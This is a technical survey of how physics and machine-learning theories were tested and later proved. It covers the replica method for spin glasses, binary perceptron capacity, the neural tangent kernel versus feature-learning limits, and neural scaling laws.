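The calculation gave a lowest energy of −√(2/π), or about −0.798, per spin. It also gave an entropy of about −0.16 per spin at zero temperature, where entropy can't be negative. Entropy at zero temperature is the logarithm of the number of arrangements that share the lowest energy, and there is always at least one. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick pointed out this problem in their 1975 paper.

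Charbonneau (2022), in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*, reconstructs from letters and interviews how physicists looked for the error. David Thouless refereed the paper and would not accept "exactly solvable" in the title. He had other people check the algebra, and they found no mistake, so one of the assumptions had to be false. In November 1975 Thouless wrote to Anderson that he suspected the assumption of equal overlaps, although the obvious candidate was letting *n* shrink to zero. Richard Palmer and Leo van Hemmen later examined the swap of limits and found no problem with it.

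Thouless and his student Jairo de Almeida published the decisive test in 1978. The dominant set of overlaps must minimize a certain function. They showed that at low temperatures the equal-overlap solution is instead a saddle point, which is unstable when some overlaps differ slightly from others. Parisi explains that the solution is a minimum when the number of replicas, *n*, is large enough, and stops being one at some value of *n* between 0 and 1. So a physicist who tested the assumption only on whole numbers of replicas would have found nothing wrong.

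The equal-overlap solution passes the test at high temperatures. Proving that it is correct wherever it passes has taken much longer, and *A quantitative replica-symmetric bound for Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026) is a recent step.

Also in 1978, Kirkpatrick and Sherrington reported simulations of 500 to 1,000 spins on an IBM mainframe. *Simulated annealing, optimization, searching for ground states* (Caracciolo, Hartmann and colleagues, 2023) gives their estimate of the lowest energy as between −0.75 and −0.77, which excludes the predicted −0.798. This was weaker evidence against the theory than the negative entropy, because a computer search can get stuck before it reaches the lowest energy, which would also make the estimate higher than the prediction. A simple method that sets the spins from one eigenvector of the couplings reaches only about −0.637, according to *A CLuP algorithm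 to practically achieve ∼0.76 SK–model ground state free energy* (2025). But the negative entropy showed only that the theory was wrong, while the simulation also provided an estimate that theorists could check a new theory against.

In *Ground-state energy and frustration of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model and related models*, Kobe (2003) later removed the doubt about the search by finding the exact lowest energies of systems of up to 90 spins. Extrapolating these to an infinite system gave −0.7636 ± 0.0004.

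### Parisi's solution

If the overlaps are not all equal, they can differ in endless ways, and Thouless doubted that anyone would find the right one. Alan Bray and Michael Moore divided the replicas into two categories and found a solution that passed the stability test. But in their solution the average of *Z*ⁿ did not approach 1 as *n* went to 0, as it should, since any positive number to the power zero is 1.

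At the end of 1978 Giorgio Parisi, a particle physicist, took up the problem and divided the replicas into groups of *m*, with one overlap for pairs in the same group and another for pairs in different groups. When *m* was a very large whole number, the negative entropy disappeared but the energy stayed at −0.798. Someone who had only the entropy as a check might have stopped there. Parisi knew from the simulation that the energy was wrong, so he tried values of *m* between 0 and 1. Groups of, for example, half a replica made even less sense, but the energy now agreed with the simulation and the entropy was only slightly negative. The referee found the construction incomprehensible but recommended publication because the numbers came out right.

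Parisi then divided the groups into smaller groups, and those into smaller ones again, without end.

| Overlaps between replicas | Lowest energy per spin | Entropy per spin at zero temperature |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | −0.798 | −0.16 |
| Groups of *m*, with *m* a very large whole number | −0.798 | 0 |
| Groups of *m*, with *m* between 0 and 1 | within the simulated range | −0.01 |
| Groups within groups, without end | −0.7633 | 0 |
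| Simulation of 1978 | −0.75 to −0.77 | |

With endless subdivision the overlaps form a continuous function *q*(*x*), for *x* between 0 and 1, and the fractional replicas drop out. The final formula maximizes an ordinary mathematical expression over the possible functions *q*(*x*). Thouless, de Almeida and Michael Kosterlitz soon checked that the new solution was stable near the temperature where the spins start to freeze. In 1983 Parisi worked out what *q*(*x*) means. A cold spin glass has many separate equilibrium states, and *x* is the probability that two independent copies of the system have an overlap of *q* or less.

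### What the proof added

The negative entropy showed the error in 1975, and the simulation narrowed down the right energy in 1978, a quarter of a century before anyone proved the formula. By the time it was proved, few physicists doubted it, though Parisi recalls that in the early 1990s he could not rule out a more complicated pattern of overlaps. A simulation gives only a few digits for a few system sizes, and a different formula might agree with Parisi's to that many digits. Until Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli did so in 2002, nobody had even proved that the energy per spin converges to a single value as *N* grows.

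Guerra then took a simpler system that he could solve exactly and gradually blended it into the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. He followed the free energy, which at zero temperature is the lowest energy. When its rate of change is compared with Parisi's expression, the difference contains an average of squares, which cannot be negative. In a 2003 paper, he concluded that Parisi's expression is at or below the true value for every choice of *q*(*x*). That includes a constant *q*, which gives the original solution, so −0.798 had to be too low or exactly right. The result also explained why Parisi had to look for the largest value, when physicists normally minimise a free energy. Michel Talagrand proved in 2006 that the best choice of *q*(*x*) gives exactly the true value.

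The two results together give the exact value at every temperature for an infinite system, which no simulation could do. Talagrand's proof also covers related models in which the spins interact in larger groups. But the proof does not justify the replica method, because Talagrand found a way around Parisi's assumptions about how the equilibrium states are arranged (Panchenko, 2012, *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*). Panchenko later proved that the states do form Parisi's hierarchy of groups within groups, under conditions that mathematicians can arrange by slightly altering the model. Parisi says that nobody can yet turn the original derivation into a proof. A physicist who uses replicas on a new problem therefore has to check the result separately.

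The model's assumptions also don't match real alloys, where the strength of an interaction depends on distance. Sherrington chose the model because he thought he could solve it, and Parisi's formula is exact only for that model. Experiments confirm, at least qualitatively, Parisi's prediction that an alloy responds more strongly to a magnetic field if it cools in the field than if the field is switched on afterwards. But Chatterjee notes that physicists still disagree about how Edwards and Anderson's lattice model behaves at low temperatures.

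### A neural network with two-valued weights

In the late 1980s Elizabeth Gardner used replicas to calculate how many patterns a neural network can store. The simplest case is the perceptron, a single unit that gives one of two answers according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Each pattern consists of random inputs and a randomly chosen correct answer. When the number of weights *N* is very large, the capacity is the largest number of patterns per weight for which some choice of weights gets every answer right.

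If the weights can be any real numbers, Gardner's calculation gives a capacity of 2, which Thomas Cover had already found in 1965 by a counting argument. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, rederived her results without replicas. So two independent calculations supported the replica method in this case.

The binary perceptron, whose weights can only be +1 or −1, is much harder. Gardner and Bernard Derrida assumed equal overlaps and got a capacity of 4/π, or about 1.27 patterns per weight. This is too high. There are 2ᴺ choices of weights, and each random pattern rules out about half of those that remain, so after α*N* patterns the average number left is 2 to the power *N*(1 − α). When α is above 1, this number shrinks to zero as *N* grows, so the capacity cannot exceed 1. Gardner and Derrida recognised that the overlaps could not all be equal.

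Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, applied the same checks that had exposed the error in the spin-glass calculation. The equal-overlap solution becomes unstable only at 1.015 patterns per weight, above the counting bound, but its entropy becomes negative at a much lower load, about 0.83. Between those two values the solution is wrong but passes the stability test, because the test compares it only with solutions very close to it and the correct one is far away. Krauth and Mézard found a consistent solution with one level of grouping, which puts the capacity exactly where the equal-overlap solution's entropy reaches zero, at about 0.833.

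They also had a rough argument that does not depend on Parisi's groups. The two-valued weight settings are the 2ᴺ corners of a cube, which all lie on a sphere. Gardner's calculation gives the fraction of the sphere's surface that stores every pattern. When that fraction falls to about 1/2ᴺ, which happens at 0.85, the region should contain about one corner. The argument is approximate because it treats the region's shape as random.

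Simulations helped less here than they had with spin glasses. Networks small enough to search gave 0.75 ± 0.05, barely compatible with the predicted 0.833, and another estimate ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. A related, more precise test used ten patterns per weight. No setting of the weights then gets every answer right, but some setting does if the weighted sums may fall on the wrong side of zero by up to a certain margin. The theory predicts a margin of 1.508 in suitable units, and simulations gave 1.52 ± 0.02. Krauth and Mézard wrote only that their solution "might be exact".

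### Proving the capacity

Mathematicians at first struggled to improve on the counting bound of 1. In the late 1990s Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and separately Talagrand, reduced it to 0.996. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*, lowered it to 0.847 by completing an argument that Krauth and Mézard had outlined.

Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value, provided that a certain function of one variable is negative almost everywhere. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved that it is at most the predicted value, under a similar condition on a function of two variables. Ordinary computer calculations suggested that both conditions hold, but could not prove it because of rounding errors.

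*The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) proves both conditions with interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps guaranteed upper and lower bounds on every number. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, as Krauth and Mézard's formula predicts. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work under Shmalo's supervision.

Even this proof needed checking. Some constants in the preprint of Ding and Sun's paper failed the interval calculation and had to be replaced. Arb, the interval software, "guarantees the arithmetic, not the formulas", as Shmalo says, and the new programs also contained two errors. One was a faulty formula that made the intervals too narrow, found when a separate calculation to 30 digits gave a value outside them. The other was a wrong sign, found by comparison with an independent program.

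The replica method had also led to the prediction that almost every successful weight setting is isolated, so that a certain fraction of all the weights must change to reach another. Gong and Li (2026) proved this in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*. Simple learning algorithms can still find successful settings by adjusting a few weights at a time. In 2015 physicists found rare regions where these settings are densely packed, and simple algorithms tend to end up there. This is consistent with Gong and Li's theorem, which allows for a tiny fraction of exceptions. Anyone who wants to know what training finds therefore has to study those exceptions rather than typical settings.

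## The neural tangent kernel: a correct theorem about networks that do not learn features

Gardner had calculated which weight settings exist, and in 2018 three researchers found an exact description of training itself. It is based on a function called the neural tangent kernel and holds in the infinite-width limit, which a network approaches as its layers get wider without bound. The theorem is correct, and wide networks follow it closely in experiments. But networks in this limit do not learn features, meaning that training hardly changes how they represent their inputs internally. Researchers noticed the problem within a year, partly because they could compare the theory's accuracy on real images with that of ordinary networks. A corrected theory now helps developers choose settings for training large language models.

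### Many small changes that add up

Take a network with one hidden layer of *n* units and, for simplicity, a single number *x* as its input. Its output is

*f*(*x*) = (1/√*n*) × the sum over all units of *a*ᵢφ(*w*ᵢ*x*)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight into unit *i*, *a*ᵢ is the weight out of it, and φ is the simple rule that each unit applies. The weights start as independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Since the *n* terms have random signs, they largely cancel, and their sum grows only like √*n*. The factor 1/√*n* therefore keeps the initial output at an ordinary size, however wide the network is.

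Suppose the network trains on one example, with input *x*₁ and correct answer *y*₁, and the loss is half the squared error.

1. The rate at which the output changes with any one weight contains the factor 1/√*n*. For *a*ᵢ the rate is φ(*w*ᵢ*x*₁)/√*n*, and for *w*ᵢ it is *a*ᵢφ′(*w*ᵢ*x*₁)*x*₁/√*n*, where φ′ is the slope of φ.
2. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its rate, so each weight moves by about 1/√*n*.
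3. The effect on the output is the movement times the rate, or about 1/*n* per weight.
4. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, so these effects add up instead of cancelling. The total change in the output does not shrink as *n* grows.

With 10,000 units, for example, each weight moves by about 0.01 and changes the output by about 0.0001, but thousands of such changes add up to about 1.

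The rates in step 1 depend on the weights, so they change during training too, but only by a fraction of about 1/√*n*. If they did not change at all, the output would be

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + the sum over all weights of (initial rate at *x*) × (movement of the weight)

where *f*₀ is the output before training. This is the linearised network. It is linear in its weights, though its output can still be a complicated function of the input.

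In a linearised network, one training step changes the output at any input *x* by

−step size × (*f*(*x*₁) − *y*₁) × *K*(*x*, *x*₁)

Here *K* is the neural tangent kernel. To calculate *K*(*x*, *x*₁), multiply each weight's rate at *x* by its rate at *x*₁ and add up the products. For the network above, this gives

*K*(*x*, *x*₁) = the average over all units of φ(*w*ᵢ*x*)φ(*w*ᵢ*x*₁) + *a*ᵢ²φ′(*w*ᵢ*x*)φ′(*w*ᵢ*x*₁)*xx*₁

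The kernel *K* measures how much training on one input affects the output at another. It is an average over the network's random units, and with very many units this average hardly depends on their particular random values. In the limit of infinite width, *K* is therefore a fixed function that theorists can calculate without building a network.

They can then predict the result of training as well. With small steps, the error on the single example shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to *K*(*x*₁, *x*₁). Once it has gone, the output at any other input is

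*f*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + [*K*(*x*, *x*₁)/*K*(*x*₁, *x*₁)] × (*y*₁ − *f*₀(*x*₁))

With many examples, *K*(*x*₁, *x*₁) becomes a table of the kernel's values for every pair of examples, and solving a set of linear equations gives the predictions. Statisticians call this kernel regression.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that, for fully connected networks of any depth, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed limit as width grows, and stays there during training. This helped explain why training succeeds. Squared error is convex in a network's outputs, even though the loss of a real network is not convex in its weights. If the kernel is fixed and positive definite (roughly, if it distinguishes all the training examples), gradient descent will therefore bring the training error to zero.

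Their proof takes the width of each layer to infinity in turn and covers only a limited training time. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for networks of large but finite width, trained to convergence. The required width grows with the number of training examples.

Jacot and colleagues noticed that each hidden unit's response changes less as the layers widen, but they remarked that the units' collective change remains significant and allows the lower layers to learn.

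### Wide networks follow the theorem

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, compared real training with the linearised formula. They proved that the two outputs differ by at most about 1/√*n* throughout training if the learning rate (step size) is below a threshold. Then they trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units to tell horses from planes in 256 photographs. The formula predicted the outputs, the loss and even the paths of individual weights well.

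They also trained a wide residual network, a popular design for image recognition, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Every layer had 1,024 channels, the convolutional equivalent of units. The network and its linearisation again behaved alike. The approximation error fell as the networks got wider and rose with the number of training examples. The group concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks might operate in this regime, but that some layers of modern networks might be far from it.

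These experiments were a good check of the mathematics and of how wide a network has to be. But they used wide layers and small learning rates, as the theorem requires, so their agreement with the theorem was weak evidence about networks that developers train with settings chosen for accuracy.

### Comparing accuracy

Another test of the theory is whether the infinitely wide network performs as well as an ordinary one. Arora and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the kernel exactly for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Earlier researchers had approximated the kernel with randomly initialised finite networks, and this lowered accuracy considerably. For a fair comparison, the group trained the ordinary networks without common aids such as data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images).

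The 11-layer kernel with pooling, which averages the final responses over all positions in the image, classified 77.43% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The matching finite network, with 1,024 channels, reached 82.92%. The kernel was far more accurate than any earlier fixed kernel, and it beat the finite network by 70.47% to 63.81% when both had three layers. But it fell behind the finite network when both were deeper and used pooling, and the group concluded that theories of this regime could not fully explain the success of neural networks.

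The learning rate, as well as finite width, could have contributed to the gap. The theorem assumes very small steps, but the group picked the learning rate that gave the finite networks the best accuracy. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) separated such factors on CIFAR-10. They began with networks trained as the theorem assumes, then added ordinary training practices.

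| Type of network | Kernel | Finite network, small learning rate | Finite network, with large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 58.3% | 46.2% | 55.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 66.8% | 60.7% | 77.5% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 77.0% | 80.6% | 82.4% |

Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and early stopping ends training before the network fits its examples perfectly. The kernel beat the fully connected network in every version in the table. Averaging the outputs of 64 such networks raised their accuracy to 58.1%, about the same as the kernel's, so most of the single network's deficit came from random variation between networks. For convolutional networks without pooling, ordinary training practices turned a 6-point deficit into a lead of almost 11 points. Large learning rates and weight decay also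 make even a wide network stop matching its kernel.

Two further results pointed to the hidden layers. Lee and colleagues usually got better accuracy from a related kernel that corresponds to training only the last layer, so in this limit, training the lower layers as well did not help and often reduced accuracy somewhat. When they shifted the test images sideways, a wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one. This agrees with the theory, which implies that an infinitely wide network of this kind cannot benefit from its convolutional filters. A narrower network with weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly.

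With better image preprocessing, the kernel with pooling reached 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, within two percentage points of the best finite network with the same preprocessing, so CIFAR-10 accuracy alone did not settle the question.

### Output scale and lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that the linear behaviour depends fundamentally on the scale of the model's output, not on its width. Almost any model will behave this way if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor.

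A toy model with a single weight *w* illustrates this. Its output is α(*w*² − 1), where α is a fixed multiplier. Training starts at *w* = 1, where the output is 0, and must raise the output to 1. If α is 1, *w* rises to 1.41, and the rate at which the output changes with *w* rises by 41%. If α is 100, *w* rises only to 1.005, and the rate by 0.5%. With the large multiplier, the output reaches its target before *w* has moved far enough for the curvature to matter. Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training.

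For a two-layer network, they proved that training becomes lazy as the width *n* grows if the factor in front of the sum shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*. The factor 1/√*n* is √*n* times as large as 1/*n*, so a theorist who uses it increases the network's scale relative to 1/*n* as the network widens, perhaps without meaning to. In an experiment, they trained networks to imitate a small network with three hidden units and 100 inputs. As the networks widened, the error on new inputs grew with the factor 1/√*n* but stayed close to zero with 1/*n*.

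The group later added tests on CIFAR-10. As they multiplied the output of VGG-11, a common convolutional network, by larger and larger numbers, its accuracy dropped and then levelled off. A widened VGG-11 reached 89.7% accuracy with standard training and only 61.7% in the lazy regime.

This 28-point gap exaggerates how much accuracy is lost through lazy training. The lazy network got only 61.0% of its training images right, and the group traced this poor fit to a numerical problem that makes the linearised network learn some patterns extremely slowly. Arora and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the kernel equations directly, and their gap was five or six points. Still, VGG-11 with its ordinary multiplier clearly did something that its linearisation could not.

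These results are compatible with the 2019 experiments of Lee and colleagues, in which a residual network matched its linearisation. Chizat and colleagues accepted that very wide networks become lazy, but claimed that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

### An infinite-width limit with feature learning

If the factor 1/√*n* causes the problem, theorists can try 1/*n*. The output then changes with each weight at a rate of about 1/*n*, so at an unchanged learning rate, training would barely change a very wide network. But if the learning rate grows in proportion to *n*, the change in each weight does not shrink with width.

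| Two-layer network of width *n* | Factor 1/√*n* | Factor 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to *n* |
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√*n* |
| Movement of each weight | about 1/√*n* | about 1 |
| Change in the output | about 1 | about 1 |
| Kernel during training | constant | changes |

Several groups studied this "mean-field" limit in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended it to deeper networks. They considered every scheme in which a multiplier on each layer's weights, the size of the initial random weights, and the learning rate vary as powers of the width. Some schemes are unstable because the network's internal values grow without limit as it widens, and in others the output never changes during training. They proved that each remaining scheme has an infinite-width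 limit that either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

The proof depends on an exponent *r*, where the last hidden layer's responses change by about 1/*n*ʳ during training. Stability requires *r* to be zero or more. The features change if *r* is zero, and the limit is a kernel if *r* is positive. The scheme of Jacot and colleagues has *r* = 1/2, as does the standard scheme in common software when its learning rate is low enough to be stable. The theorem assumes particular smooth forms of φ and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width.

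The kernel limit's failure to account for pretraining is a stronger objection to it than a gap of a few points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Developers often pretrain a network on one task and reuse its hidden layers for another. In the kernel limit, pretraining does not change those layers, so it is useless. Yang and Hu tested this on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. In the kernel limit, the numbers for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit, cities and states separated into two groups. The feature-learning limit also beat finite networks on a test of word analogies, and the finite networks came closer to its performance as they got wider.

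### From the limit to a tuning method

Yang and Hu gave the name "maximal update parameterisation" to the feature-learning scheme in which every layer's weights change as much as they can without making the network unstable. Compared with the standard scheme, it starts the output layer with smaller weights and scales the learning rate with width separately for each layer. They predicted that as the width *n* grew, the largest usable learning rate would shrink like 1/*n* in the standard scheme and stay constant in the new one. Experiments on CIFAR-10 with networks of different widths confirmed both predictions.

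This suggested a way to save computing power when searching for a large network's best learning rate, since each guess requires a training run. If training approaches a limit as the network widens, the best learning rate should approach a limit too, so a developer could find it on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. This derivation is heuristic, and the theorem does not give the width at which the best learning rate is close to its limit.

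*Tensor Programs V* (2022) presents the method and uses it to tune a language model with billions of parameters by testing settings on a far smaller one. The compute needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. Trying 20 learning rates on a model a hundredth of the size, with the same text, therefore takes about a fifth of the compute of one full run, instead of the 20 full runs needed to try them on the large model.

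### Testing the new theory's assumptions

The method makes predictions about expensive training runs, so other researchers had good reason to test it. They found that several of its assumptions needed revision.

One assumption is about how a change in a layer's weights combines with the layer's inputs. Each unit adds up *n* products. If the change is aligned with the inputs, most of the products have the same sign and the sum grows like *n*. If the signs are random, it grows only like √*n*, so the two cases need different learning rates. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) proves that maximal update is the only stable scheme in Yang and Hu's family that meets a certain condition on the sizes of the weights and their changes. But *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), by Everett and colleagues, treats the degree of alignment as a variable instead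 of fixing it in advance. They work out the cases of full alignment and no alignment, and in both, every scheme they consider, including the standard one, can learn features if each layer has a suitable learning rate. They also propose a ratio for measuring alignment during training, so that an experiment can replace the assumption.

Yang and Hu's theory scales the width of a network but not its depth. In a residual network, each layer adds its contribution to a running total. If the contributions were independent, the total would grow like the square root of the number of layers, and multiplying each by 1/√depth would keep it steady. If they point the same way, the factor has to be 1/depth. Theorists had derived a consistent limit for each. *Don't be lazy* (2025), by Dey and colleagues, compares both with plain maximal update on language models:

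| Depth of the model | Factor 1/√depth | Factor 1/depth |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 19.6% more computation | 11.8% less computation |
| 179 layers | 23.7% more computation | 34.4% less computation |

The figures compare the computation needed to reach the same loss. The factor 1/√depth did worse than no correction for depth, although its mathematics is sound. In 2026 Simon and colleagues were still unsure which of the two limits is more important to study.

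Weight decay caused a larger problem. The usual software multiplies each weight at every step by 1 − (learning rate × decay setting). Maximal update lowers the learning rate of the hidden layers as the network widens, so it also weakens the decay. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step removes 0.1% of a weight. In a network eight times as wide, the learning rate is an eighth as large, so each step removes only 0.0125%. "Independent" weight decay removes the same fraction at every width.

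In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), Kosson and colleagues tested these variants on language models with up to a billion parameters, trained on up to 20 billion tokens (pieces of text). The best learning rate carried over well from narrow to wide models only with independent weight decay. With the usual kind it carried over poorly in longer runs, and with no decay the result was in between. They argue that independent decay is a central reason the method works, because it counteracts maximal update's own scaling and keeps the rate of feature learning steady across widths. If so, Yang and Hu were right about what has to stay constant, but their scaling rule alone does not keep it constant through a long run. Their theorem covers a fixed number of steps as the width goes to infinity, while developers train networks of moderate width for a very long time.

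### A detour or a necessary step

Some of the history suggests that the kernel was a detour. The mean-field limit appeared in the same year and already allowed features to change. The factor 1/√*n* keeps a network's internal values at a reasonable size before training, but nobody had shown that it was the right choice for studying training itself. In 2020, Lee and colleagues still described wide networks as the most promising direction for theory, even though their own experiments had shown how ordinary training practices break the match with the kernel.

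The case that the kernel was a necessary step is stronger, at least for deep networks. The early mean-field results covered one hidden layer. Yang and Hu handled deeper networks with a technique from Yang's earlier papers, where he used it to prove kernel limits for many architectures. Feature learning had motivated that whole series of papers from the start. The kernel theory also made definite predictions, so researchers could measure how far real networks departed from them and look for the cause, whereas a vaguer theory of training might have survived much longer.

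The detour was also short. The kernel paper appeared in June 2018, the first version of the lazy training paper in December, and the CIFAR-10 comparison the following April. The accuracy comparison did more to limit the damage than the tests of whether wide networks obey the theorem, because wide networks would have passed those tests whether or not useful networks work that way.

### Where linearised theory still predicts well

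The theorem remains useful when features do not need to change much. Arora (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, reports that a convolutional kernel beat ResNet-34, a standard deep network, by 1 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 when both were trained on 10 to 640 images. With so few examples, a network may have too little information to learn good features, and the kernel's predictions vary less from run to run. Finite networks also began to behave like the kernel at smaller widths than the proofs require.

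Linearised networks are also among the few models whose error on new data theorists can calculate accurately from the architecture and training data. According to Simon and colleagues, linearised networks reproduce several effects seen in real networks, including power laws relating error to the amount of data. But these models often overestimate how many examples a real network needs, because a real network can learn which features of the data matter.

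Fine-tuning, which adapts a pretrained network to a narrower purpose through further training, may be the most important case. Simon and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that language models stay close to their linearisation during fine-tuning. This does not conflict with the result that pretraining is useless in the kernel limit, because the starting point is different. Jacot and colleagues calculated the kernel at random weights, where the features are random. A researcher studying fine-tuning calculates it at the pretrained weights, where useful features already exist and small movements may be enough. The researcher has to measure this kernel on the pretrained network, because it cannot be derived from the architecture alone. The formula no longer applies if fine-tuning moves the weights far enough to change the features.

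## Neural scaling laws: measurements that came before their explanation

A language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model and give it more text. Researchers found these curves, known as neural scaling laws, through measurement at a time when learning theory predicted the wrong slope. Developers now use them to plan training runs that cost millions of dollars. Theorists have since proposed several explanations, but most predict a curve of the same shape, so the shape is weak evidence for any one of them.

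### What an exponent implies

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted this with a power law,

loss = (constant/*N*)^α

where *N* is the number of parameters (weights). The scaling exponent α says how fast the loss falls as *N* grows. They estimated it at 0.076 for model size when text is plentiful, and at 0.095 for the amount of text when the model is large enough.

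Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.52, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 5% to 8%. Training on ten times as much text multiplies the loss by 0.80. A developer would need about 9,000 times as many parameters to halve the loss through model size alone.

This formula must fail eventually, because it lets the loss fall to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Later researchers usually add a constant *E*, the irreducible loss:

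loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *D* is the number of training tokens. The exponents are much larger in this form because they describe only the part of the loss that can still shrink. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated *E* at 1.82, α at 0.35 and β at 0.37. With unlimited text, their formula implies that going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters cuts the loss by 17%, close to the 16% that Kaplan's exponent gives. For the next tenfold increase, their formula gives a cut of only 9% while Kaplan's exponent gives 16% again, so two formulas can agree over the whole range of an experiment and still differ just beyond it.

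### From learning curves to Chinchilla

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data, using about 50 years of processor time. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and in all four the error fell as a power law in the amount of data.

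Most earlier theory gave exponents of 0.5 or 1. For example, estimating a coin's bias from *m* tosses gives a typical error of about 1/√*m*, an exponent of 0.5. The group measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. With an exponent of 0.5, ten times as much data removes 68% of the error, and with 0.07 it removes 15%. The theorems were still true, but some assumed that the chosen type of network could represent the correct answer exactly, which the group could not ensure with real data. The group also found that better architectures lowered the whole error curve without changing its slope.

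Kaplan and colleagues, at OpenAI, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute a larger model must be trained on less text. They found that the best model size grows like compute to the power 0.73, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". By their estimate, ten times the compute should go to a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text.

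They also noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other. With the best use of compute *C*, the loss was predicted to fall as *C*^−0.05. But the amount of text grew so slowly with compute that the data law allowed the loss to fall only as about *C*^−0.03. The two curves cross at about 10²⁴ operations, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one of the laws had to fail by then. If text grew as *C*^0.5 instead, the data law would allow *C*^−0.048, and the contradiction would almost disappear.

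Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached that conclusion by experiment. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and estimated the exponent for the best model size in three ways:

1. Taking the lowest loss that any training run reached at each level of compute gave 0.50.
2. Training models of different sizes with equal compute, and fitting a parabola to find the best size, gave 0.49.
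3. Fitting the formula with *E* to all the final losses gave 0.46.

Model size and training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and had been trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

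That was a severe test of the claim that Gopher was too large, but comparing two large models gives little evidence about the exact exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio of 20 only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run.

### Why the exponents disagreed

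Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every run, so a model they assessed early still had a high learning rate and a worse loss than it could have reached.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it in stages, using over 900 training runs. They started with an exponent near 0.88, which was Kaplan's value before an adjustment for batch size (the amount of text processed per training step) lowered it to 0.73.

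| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Computation in the last layer counted | 0.71 |
| Warm-up shortened for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate schedule matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, with no schedule | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's internal values into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. Warm-up is the opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. These models had to train on extra text to get past it, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

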